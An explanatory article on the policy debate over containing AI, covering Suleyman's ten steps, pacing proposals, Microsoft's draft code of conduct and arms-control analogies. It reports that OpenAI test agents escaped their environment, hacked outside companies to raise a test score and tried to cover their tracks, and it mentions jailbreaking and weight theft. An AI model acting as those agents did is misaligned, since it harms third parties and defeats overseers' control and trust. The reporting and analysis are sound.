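# The debate over whether AI can be contained by regulation

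## What it means to contain AI, and who disagrees

The debate over AI containment is about whether governments, companies and the public can keep advanced artificial intelligence under lasting human control, and whether they should try. The term entered the debate largely through Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, argues that societies have rarely held back a powerful technology but must do so with AI. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, were also saying that AI development needed to slow down. Sceptics doubt that any law can limit for long who has a technology that is easy to copy and keeps getting cheaper. Some of them think that trying to contain AI would do more damage than letting it spread.

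### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful answers. Suleyman (2024) wrote in *Containment for AI* that the best models had grown from millions of parameters to trillions in a few years, and that the computation used to train large models had grown a billionfold over a decade. This computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes so much compute that few companies can afford it.

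Much of the argument about containment depends on the difference between the cost of making an AI model and the cost of copying it, which is almost nothing.

Some developers keep a model's weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet. These developers can watch for misuse, turn customers away, alter the model or switch it off. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run, study and change without asking anyone. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on their governance, these models make new research possible and broaden access to powerful tools. But developers cannot recall them, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions).

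A developer cannot recall released model weights the way a car maker recalls a faulty car, which is a single object with a registered owner. No register lists who has the weights, they run without contacting the developer, and anyone with the file can make a thousand copies in an afternoon. A government could still forbid companies to host or sell the model, and large companies would probably obey, but the people the government most worries about would keep their copies. Those people are limited by compute, since weights are useless without enough chips to run them, though running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

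How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned assessment by independent experts, estimated in a November 2025 update that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. On that estimate, a company that keeps a dangerous capability behind its own safeguards delays its wider availability by only months, unless something else slows other developers.

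### Three meanings of containment

In his book, Suleyman defined containment as the power to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in the laboratory or already in use (reprinted by his publisher as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, 2025). Nobody can close down an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so by this definition part of AI is already uncontained. In an essay the following year, he gave a softer definition, describing a set of technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that reinforce one another and keep society in control of AI. He wrote that the aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". The two definitions are compatible if societies hold the power to close technologies down but seldom use it. They still differ on what counts as failure, because AI that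 spread widely but did little harm would meet the essay's definition and might not meet the book's.

The Cold War strategy that the essay's subtitle proposes to adapt is that of the American diplomat George Kennan. *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), published in *Foreign Affairs* under the pseudonym "X", called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". Kennan meant that the United States should meet Soviet pressure with counter-force wherever it appeared. Suleyman borrows the breadth and patience of this programme, but he wants a balance of power between people and their tools rather than the containment of an enemy. Kennan expected sustained pressure to lead to either the break-up or the mellowing of Soviet power, whereas Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, expects the work of containing AI that keeps improving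 itself to go on "constantly, in perpetuity".

Engineers use "containment" more narrowly, to mean keeping one AI system inside the environment they built for it. "Confinement" is a clearer name for this. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman wrote that containment does not mean putting AI in a sealed box, except for rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens. By 2025, though, he was using "contain" to mean "secure and control" and applying it to a single superintelligent system, so his own usage shifts between the broad and narrow senses.

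The differences show up when something goes wrong. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model from a company's servers. The model has not broken out by itself, and the stolen copy may never run. But society has lost much of its control, because the developer cannot monitor the copy or shut it off. Whether Kennan would have cared depends on the thief. A rival state with large data centres would gain a strategic asset, while a theft by a domestic criminal gang would not affect the balance between states.

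An agent escaping its test environment is nearly the reverse case, and this has happened. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Reuters reported, in a story FBC News ran as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), that the agent had managed to "escape containment", which is accurate in the engineers' sense. In Suleyman's sense the failure was partial, because a developer can stop an agent as long as its model runs on the developer's machines. OpenAI did pause its own training afterwards. An agent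 that copied its own weights to computers elsewhere would combine this case with the theft, and would be much worse than either.

A ban on exporting advanced chips comes closest to Kennan's idea of containment, since it applies steady pressure to a rival at a chosen point. It can also help society control AI by limiting who can train and run large models, but it doesn't restrict companies at home and has no effect on an agent loose in an American data centre. In a 2023 Axios interview, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman said that the thinking behind export controls on China could also apply domestically, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

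Because of this overlap, a measure that one government regards as safety policy can look to its rival like the old containment. When American companies began to call for a slowdown in September 2026, China described it as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

### Alignment, pauses and pacing

Alignment means giving an AI system the right aims, so that it does not try to do harm. Containment limits what can happen whatever the system's aims are. Suleyman thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance) would need both, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to guarantee either. Neither can easily replace the other, because someone can fine-tune a well-aligned open-weight model to have different aims, and the limits on a badly aligned system have to hold even if it is cleverer than the people who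 designed them.

The two can also pull apart. Anthropic shapes its model Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help even Anthropic. One can see this as a safeguard, since a model that refuses bad orders is harder for its own maker to misuse. Suleyman sees a threat. As Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported, he argues that Anthropic is training Claude to think it may be conscious, and that an AI which believes its welfare and rights are under attack could become impossible to control. (He is not a disinterested critic. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, and he has said that Microsoft wants to "eliminate" what it pays for Anthropic's models.)

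A pause temporarily stops the training of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, proposed one in a 2023 open letter. Pacing slows progress without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, popularised the term, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

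An earlier and still weaker request came in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms prepared but did not ask for a slowdown now.

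Pacing AI development depends on containment, because someone has to know who is training which models and be able to make them wait. Pacing also affects only developers at the frontier. Slowing the next model does not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

### Who holds which position

Besides Suleyman and Amodei, three groups matter. The first wants to ban the most dangerous systems. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for a prohibition.

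Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that resilience is a better goal than restricting who has AI, because restrictions concentrate power and leave society fragile when they fail. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes resilience as a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

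Others oppose new rules of any kind. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said AI needs no regulation, and thinks Trump is a fool for saying so. Trump's first executive order on AI in his second term, in January 2025, was about "removing barriers to American leadership". Axios found a related fear among American companies and policymakers that China would take the lead in AI if the United States alone slowed down.

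| Position | Holder | Greatest fear | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad containment | Suleyman | AI spreads to everyone, including people who would misuse it, before society can control it | Licensing, technical safety work, audits, treaties and a changed company culture |
| Pacing by law | Amodei | AI that builds better AI outruns people's ability to understand and control it | Legal duties for frontier developers, with outside checks and limits on speed |
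| Halt by treaty | Browne | A superintelligence that no state can control and that could end humanity | An international prohibition |
| Resilience instead of control | Narayanan and Kapoor | Restrictions concentrate power and leave society fragile | Stronger defences against misuse, with AI widely available |
| Opposition to new rules | Trump | The United States loses its lead | No new regulation of AI |

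Some people don't fit neatly into one row of the table, and Suleyman is the obvious example. He calls it "inevitable" that AI will spread as the printing press and the combustion engine did, yet he wants it contained. Under the strict definition of containment in his book, these views nearly contradict each other. His favourite success story suggests a way to reconcile them. He told Axios that aircraft are "unbelievably safe" thanks to an extremely strict licensing regime. Aircraft are everywhere, so licensing contained their danger rather than their number. But an airliner is large, expensive and easy for an inspector to find. If downloaded weights are too unlike airliners for licensing to work on them, Suleyman's position loses its best support.

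In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not take the lead, but he also set out principles for a law to slow it down. An obvious objection is that pacing is infeasible for the same reason as a pause, since a company or country that slows alone still risks losing. Amodei replies that pacing requires less, because companies in democratic countries would slow together while export controls protected their lead over China. His plan therefore depends on how large that lead is and how long it lasts. He has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), while insisting that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison (2026) noted.

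The Trump administration has not kept to a single position either. After Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that an unreleased model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software, the administration took on what Axios called an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper. Amodei said a later White House accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to his own proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

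Some people who want a halt also fear concentrated power, the same fear that drives much of the case for resilience. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international agreement against dangerous AI, treated the power that a controllable superintelligence would give its owner as a separate worry from extinction.

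Some of the sharpest critics of the industry's proposals want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he rejects Suleyman's premise, writing that nothing about the AI future is inevitable and that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable. He opposes letting the AI industry police itself, especially under the direction of the company he thinks is winning the race.

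## The argument for containment and its ten steps

Karpf rejects inevitability, but that is only the first premise of Suleyman's case. Suleyman adds several more in *The Coming Wave* and in his January 2024 essay "Containment for AI", and a reader can accept one without accepting the next.

### From spread to the narrow path

Suleyman starts with a claim about technology in general. People make useful inventions cheaper and easier to use, others copy them, and the inventions eventually spread everywhere. His usual example is the printing press. Europe had one in the 1440s and, Suleyman writes, around 1,000 presses fifty years later. He allows nuclear weapons as an exception, though "at best a very partial and uneasy" one. *The Coming Wave* counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe, according to Brad Worley's review for the US Air Force's university press.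 AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) together make up the 25th.

He then argues that AI is harder to contain than most of its predecessors, because of four features that Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review for an American military journal, set out in turn:

- AI is general. A model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help someone else design a poison, so a rule against the dangerous use tends to catch the useful one as well.
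- It evolves very fast, which leaves lawmakers writing rules for last year's systems.
- Its effects are asymmetric, meaning that a few people could do damage that once took an army.
- It is increasingly autonomous, so controlling the people who use it may no longer be enough.

The next premise is that states want AI for power, companies want it for profit, and many researchers want to publish what they find. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman said that "the entire ecosystem of creation defaults to production".

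Suleyman also relied on this premise to defend his own work. At the time he ran a start-up, Inflection AI, which was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and planned to train a model with 10 to 100 times the compute behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Wiblin asked whether he was speeding up the race even though he wanted to buy time. Suleyman replied that others would build such models with or without him, and that taking part gave him a say in the rules. One reader commented under the interview that only four or five companies were in the race, and that a chief executive who wanted to reduce the risk would at least try to get them to slow down together before dismissing the idea as hopeless. That seems right, and it weakens the premise, because the incentives facing a handful of executives who all know one another are not like the forces that spread the plough. Suleyman has since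 moved towards the reader's view. In September 2026 he told Reuters that it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs", as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports.

If AI spreads without limit, Suleyman expects catastrophe eventually, because its powers will be "in the hands of CEOs, street vendors, and terrorists alike". In 2023 he worried mainly about what people would do with AI. He told Wiblin that the primary threat was "the proliferation of power", with small groups gaining abilities that only states had held, and that AI pursuing its own agenda would become a legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve years. He also thought that talk of superintelligence had done the policy debate a disservice. Worley finds the whole premise overstated and complains that Suleyman dwells on worst cases and passes over the possibility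 that societies will gradually adapt to these technologies.

The last premise rules out total control, the obvious answer to such a danger. To prevent every misuse, a government would have to watch every laboratory and every large computer, and whoever ran the surveillance could turn it on the public. Suleyman calls the threat from centralised power "equally bad". He concludes that democracies must find a narrow path between chaos and a surveillance state, and warns that they will have to stay on it permanently.

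### The ten steps

The book's final chapter lists ten steps along this path. Suleyman pictures them as concentric circles, with the engineers who build AI at the centre and the general public at the edge. He borrows from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose plan for guarding against engineered pandemics is to delay, detect and defend. Most of the ten steps are forms of defence. They limit what happens once people have a technology, while delay limits who has it.

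| Step | Who acts | What it would change | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Researchers, with public and company money | Developers could test, constrain and switch off their systems | Harm |
| 2. Audits | Outside inspectors | Outsiders could check what developers say about safety | Harm |
| 3. Choke points | Governments and chip suppliers | Fewer actors could train large models soon | Spread, for a time |
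| 4. Makers | Developers, and critics who join them | Safety would enter the design from the start | Harm |
| 5. Businesses | Founders, boards and investors | Profit would no longer be the only motive | Harm |
| 6. Government | National governments | The state could build AI, license it and cushion its effects | Both |
| 7. Alliances | Governments together | Common limits would cross borders | Both |
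| 8. Culture | Engineers and scientists | Laboratories would share their failures openly | Harm |
| 9. Movements | The public | Politicians and companies would feel pressure to act | Neither directly |
| 10. Coherence | Everyone above | The other nine would fit together | Neither directly |

Technical safety comes first because so few people work on it. Suleyman wants a safety effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, rigorous tests before release, a reliable off switch, and a law that makes companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. Audits would verify all this. Inspectors would need a right of access to the models and would attack them in controlled conditions to find weak points, a practice known as red teaming. When Wiblin asked which voluntary commitments should become law, Suleyman put "scale audits" at the top, which would require every developer to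 disclose the size of its latest model. Disclosure doesn't limit anyone by itself, but a government can't restrict the largest models if it doesn't know who has them.

Choke points are the only one of the ten steps aimed directly at the spread of AI. A few firms dominate advanced chip production (Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC manufactures them and ASML supplies the machines), and about six companies dominate cloud computing, so governments can put pressure on these companies. Suleyman expects such pressure to slow AI only for a while, and only in some places.

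Steps four and five are aimed at people inside the industry. Developers would have to prove that their products are safe. Critics would stop writing opinion pieces and learn to build, since in Suleyman's view "credible critics must become practitioners". Companies would adopt hybrid structures that tie profit to a social purpose, something he says he worked for when he helped found DeepMind. Such a company might hold back a dangerous model, which would limit spread a little, but only until a less scrupulous competitor caught up.

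The sixth step combines several policies that work differently. Governments would build technology themselves so that officials understand it, and would keep a public record of the harms it does. They would license the most capable systems, which restricts who may develop them. They would also tax capital and automation and pay for retraining. The taxes and retraining are meant to help workers live with AI and would not restrict it. The seventh step would extend the limits abroad through an equivalent of the nuclear treaties and a new inspectorate, the AI Audit Authority.

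Governments have the least direct control over culture and movements. Suleyman wants researchers to report mistakes openly and get used to caution, and he wants a mass movement to demand controls. People in technology like to say that "we" can fix the problems we create, he writes, but "there is no functional 'we' here", so he proposes to build one. The tenth step, coherence, is to make sure the other nine support one another.

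So only the third, sixth and seventh steps would limit who has AI, and all three depend on states. If those three fail, the others could still reduce the harm AI does, which would satisfy the softer definition of containment in Suleyman's essay. But they could not give anyone the power to shut AI down, which the definition in his book requires.

### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The book opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", and the chapter before the ten steps is called "Containment Must Be Possible". In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book defends the first claim. They find that part compelling but have trouble with the second claim.

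The move from one title to the other is logically invalid. If uncontained AI would bring catastrophe, people have a very strong reason to contain it if they can, but it does not follow that they can. Similarly, a patient may need a new liver to survive when no donor is available. The principle that "ought implies can" does not help Suleyman either, because it also implies that if containment is impossible, nobody has a duty to achieve it.

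There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to read the second title as Suleyman's aircraft example suggests, as a claim about harm rather than spread. The 2024 essay leans toward this reading when it describes containment as capable "both of checking" proliferation "and addressing its consequences". This reading removes the contradiction but makes the argument much less dramatic, because he is then asking for something close to what the advocates of resilience want.

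The other repair treats the second title as a decision to try. When the stakes are high enough, a small chance of success can justify a large effort, as when a patient with poor odds reasonably accepts an unpleasant treatment. This works as long as the attempt itself does little damage, and Suleyman's own last premise is that some attempts would do a great deal. Safety research and audits are easy to justify because they do little harm, but a regime that inspected private computers for forbidden models would need a good chance of working. The argument from need therefore can't replace an estimate of the odds for each step. Suleyman seems partly aware of this. When someone compared his wish to limit open releases of future models to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, he called it "a very good rebuttal" and "absolutely spot on", and said only that people must have the conversation.

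Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the steps "deeply naive and unrealistic", and their best example is the proposed Apollo programme for AI safety. They cite the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not lift people out of its ghettos. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone agreed on the goal and could see when the astronauts had reached it. AI safety seems to them more like poverty, because the parties disagree about what a solution would be. They also doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Suleyman accuses elites of "pessimism aversion", a habit of looking away from bad news, and Mitcham and Fuchs wonder whether his ten steps are an example of it.

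Parts of AI safety do have an agreed test, such as whether an operator can reliably shut a system down, and funding can produce progress on those parts. The question about detection is harder to answer, because none of the ten steps explains how the AI Audit Authority would find a training run that a government wanted to hide.

Worley thinks that most if not all of the steps are "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost they involve. He adds that Suleyman undermines his own appeal by showing at length how earlier attempts at containment failed. The complaint about cost goes too far. The United States was already restricting chip exports to China when Worley wrote, and Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators permanent access, so weak versions of the second and third steps exist, though the treaty and the mass movement do not. Worley's other complaint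 is partly unfair, since an author who hid the failures would deserve less trust. But because Suleyman argues that containment nearly always fails, he needs to explain why this attempt would go differently, and the size of the danger doesn't explain that.

Khooshabeh and Underwood, a cognitive scientist and a colonel who both work for the US Army, accept Suleyman's account of the problem but object to his reliance on the nation-state to solve it. They argue that no state can expect to contain American or Chinese advances alone, because almost anyone could eventually use them, and that states which follow the logic of competition will not cooperate. In their view, containment requires governments to give up some sovereignty, through anything from modest concessions to a literal world government. Suleyman's seventh step already calls for treaties, so the disagreement is about how far states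 must change before they would sign and keep one. His premise about incentives favours the reviewers, because if geopolitical rivalry drives every state to build AI, it will also tempt every state to cheat on a treaty.

Suleyman's best reply to all of them is that the steps do not have to succeed completely. They buy time and reinforce one another.

"Buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable", he writes, and even a year's delay could matter a great deal if researchers used it to find a flaw or hospitals used it to secure their networks. But a delay is only as useful as what people do with it, and it has to be renewed. The 80,000 Hours summary of the book describes the tenth step as a warning against relying too much on delay, and the aim as a new and fairly stable state of affairs. The book itself, however, says that "the narrow path must be walked forever from here on out". If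 there is no stable state to reach, governments have to keep delaying the technology as it gets cheaper, and each effort gains them less time.

Whether mutual reinforcement helps depends on how the steps connect. Suppose, for illustration, that containment fails if any of the ten steps fails, and that each step has an independent 80% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Now suppose instead that the steps make up for each other's weaknesses, with each independently stopping half of the dangerous attempts that reach it. Then only about one attempt in 1,000 gets past all ten.

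Some of Suleyman's steps depend on one another, while others help on their own. A treaty does little without audits to verify it, and audits do little if inspectors have no legal right of access. An off switch or a habit of reporting accidents does some good even if every treaty fails. The reply therefore works quite well for accidents and ordinary misuse, where preventing most cases counts as success. It works badly for the catastrophes that Suleyman fears most, where even one successful attempt in 1,000 may be too many.

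### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024, and in November 2025 he announced a team there to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He describes systems that stay subordinate to people, specialize in particular fields and have little freedom to act alone. His main example is medicine, where, by his figures, a Microsoft system solved 85% of a journal's difficult diagnostic puzzles, while human doctors managed about 20% at best. Suleyman argues that such systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" because they are narrower.

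*The Coming Wave* says that AI is hard to contain because it is general, and that a "constrained, single-task technology" would be far easier to contain. Humanist superintelligence is his attempt to avoid this problem by building the easier kind. The idea is sensible as far as it goes, but his own examples don't all fit it. Alongside medicine he lists an AI companion for everyone that would help with learning, work and daily life, which is a very broad purpose. Microsoft's coding model for programmers is broader than it sounds, because, as he told *Fortune* the following September, "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems." The plan also does nothing about competitors who prefer to build general systems. He concedes that less safe versions of superintelligence may develop faster, and calls this a collective action problem.

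The timing can also be read less generously. Until that autumn, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all tasks) and capped how much computation it could use to train a model, Fortune (2025) reported. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that the company meant to catch up in a crowded race. The cap was a numerical limit on a leading company's training, roughly the kind a licensing law might set, and Suleyman introduced his more careful superintelligence as Microsoft got free of it. His caution is compatible with leaving the cap behind, since a commercial cap protects a business partner rather than the public. Still, he had told Wiblin two years earlier that he would step back from autonomy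 and recursive self-improvement (AI that produces more capable AI) when the time came. Now he was setting out to build superintelligence, and within days he also called it an "anti-goal", presumably meaning the unlimited kind, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025).

He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would abandon any system that might "run away from us", as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. He called containment and alignment "red lines" for releasing a superintelligent tool.

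In January 2026 Suleyman argued that the industry should secure containment before it works on alignment, in a post that the news item *Microsoft AI CEO* summarises. He said developers who pursue superintelligence without first ensuring control are working in the wrong order. By containment he meant control over a single system. His order makes sense if one doubts that anybody can confirm an AI's aims from the outside, since the limits do not depend on those aims. But the case for it weakens as systems become more intelligent. Engineers can test limits against behaviour they understand, and by Suleyman's own account nobody understands what a constantly improving superintelligence would do.

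### What Microsoft has agreed to

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its MAI family of models. The draft runs to 37 pages, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), and Suleyman compared it to a constitution. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), an analysis for businesses that might deploy the models, describes three ranks of authority: the code, then the companies that build products on the models, then the users. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide records of its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it needs an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it until someone reauthorises it. Instructions it finds in files or on web pages carry no authority by default.

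The draft also calls for a model to fail at its task if succeeding would seriously breach the code. That clause is directly relevant to the escape of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score. Suleyman called the episode "a warning shot", and told Reuters that roughly 700 agents had taken part and had at times tried to cover their tracks.

These are good rules, and several are specific enough for an outsider to test. But they are duties for models. Under a duty for Microsoft, the company would commit not to release a model that fails a certain test, and would name the person who checks. Hennis points out that the draft does not cover other developers' models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them, that Microsoft was not yet training any model on it, and that Microsoft describes it as a north star and not a guarantee of present performance. The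 draft also does not change the law or existing contracts. Microsoft asked for six weeks of public comment and planned a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide the models it develops from 2027. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and not as a control.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), a separate document, comes closer to an obligation because it describes work that people at the company do. For each high-risk capability it tracks, Microsoft models how someone might cause harm with it and uses the results to direct its red teaming. The framework covers dangers to national security and large-scale dangers to public safety.

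That September, Suleyman mainly asked the rest of the industry for openness. Coordination, he said, "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties", a modest form of the second of his ten steps. When Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, asked whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other companies were discussing, Suleyman declined to say. He listed obstacles to placing outside evaluators within AI companies: finding a neutral party, defining the job, setting a date and settling the details with regulators. These obstacles are real, but Amodei had committed Anthropic to such evaluators two days earlier without waiting for them to be resolved. Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went no further than welcoming "deliberate pacing".

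None of this requires Microsoft to stop training a model, keep one off the market or allow inspections. The pledge to halt a runaway system comes closest, but Microsoft decides which systems qualify. In 2023 Axios described Suleyman as on a mission to persuade Washington that governments should license powerful AI. By September 2026 he was saying that people should not automatically regard regulation as bad (Gao, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*). A licensing law could cover the models Microsoft hosts as well as those it makes, and it would still apply if Suleyman left the company.

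## What past attempts to control technologies show

Suleyman cites the internal combustion engine, as well as the printing press, to support his premise that every foundational technology spreads. In the 1870s, a few engines ran in German workshops. Carl Benz invented his first car in 1885 and had sold only 69 by 1893. The world now has more than two billion engines. Their number doubled roughly every five years, as did the number of early presses.

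The figures show how fast a technology can spread when people want it. They can't show that every technology spreads, because only those that did are called "foundational". They also count machines, not the people who went without them. Printing in Ottoman Turkish began only in the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about how much of the delay came from official hostility and how much from weak demand. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. Cases where people with some power tried to hold a technology back are a fairer test of the premise.

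### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the first plan for nuclear control, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance.

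Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to work towards disarmament. The other parties promised never to build them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) calls these obligations "asymmetric", which understates the difference.

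In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, broke its rules and left. Maas estimates that governments began or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes, so roughly three in four ended without a lasting arsenal. One of these was South Africa's, which produced six bombs that the government later dismantled. These figures slightly overstate the treaty's effect, because they include programmes that governments only considered and because some governments gave up when an ally protected them or the money ran out.

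The evidence shows that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. Suleyman objects that thousands of warheads remain and that accidents and close calls have been frequent. Both points are true, but they concern the danger from countries that already have the weapons.

Physics made nuclear weapons much easier to control. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can make, and inspectors can count the material and detect its radiation. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes Emilio Segrè, a physicist on the first bomb project, as saying that all the project's plans would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Kembery adds that controlling bombs would have been far harder if they had been easier to build.

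The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is under strain. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, the May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each broken down over a single regional dispute. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty and its inspections continue after a failed conference, but such a failure suggests that states must keep working to maintain the agreement.

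### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is stricter on paper than the nuclear treaty because it bans the weapons for everyone, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug business and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it until defectors came forward and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

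*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study that goes back to ancient prohibitions, counts the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the ban as a warning, because military AI would probably be even harder to inspect than biological weapons. The two papers judge the ban by different criteria. Nearly every state has stayed away from biological weapons, but the treaty failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history.

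According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of coordination problems, the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention did surprisingly little damage to the balance of power, partly because germ weapons are unreliable and hard to control. A secret lead in AI could affect that balance much more.

Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States objected that inspectors would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably detecting violations. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman suggesting that this problem is a general reason arms control is rare. A state may prefer to pay for an arms race if proving its compliance would also reveal its secrets.

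### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies that wanted to sell it abroad usually had to limit its keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough that an intelligence agency could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key, the length Americans could use at home, would take about 300 trillion trillion (2⁸⁸) times as much work.

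Individuals soon got around US limits on exporting strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies spread overseas. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it to recreate the program. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit key, the length generally allowed for export, in eight days. The government raised the limits in stages and dropped most of them in January 2000.

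American export controls on encryption mostly affected people they weren't meant to stop. Anyone who looked for strong encryption could get it, while ordinary customers abroad spent much of the 1990s using the weak version that American companies were allowed to ship. The damage also outlasted the law. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

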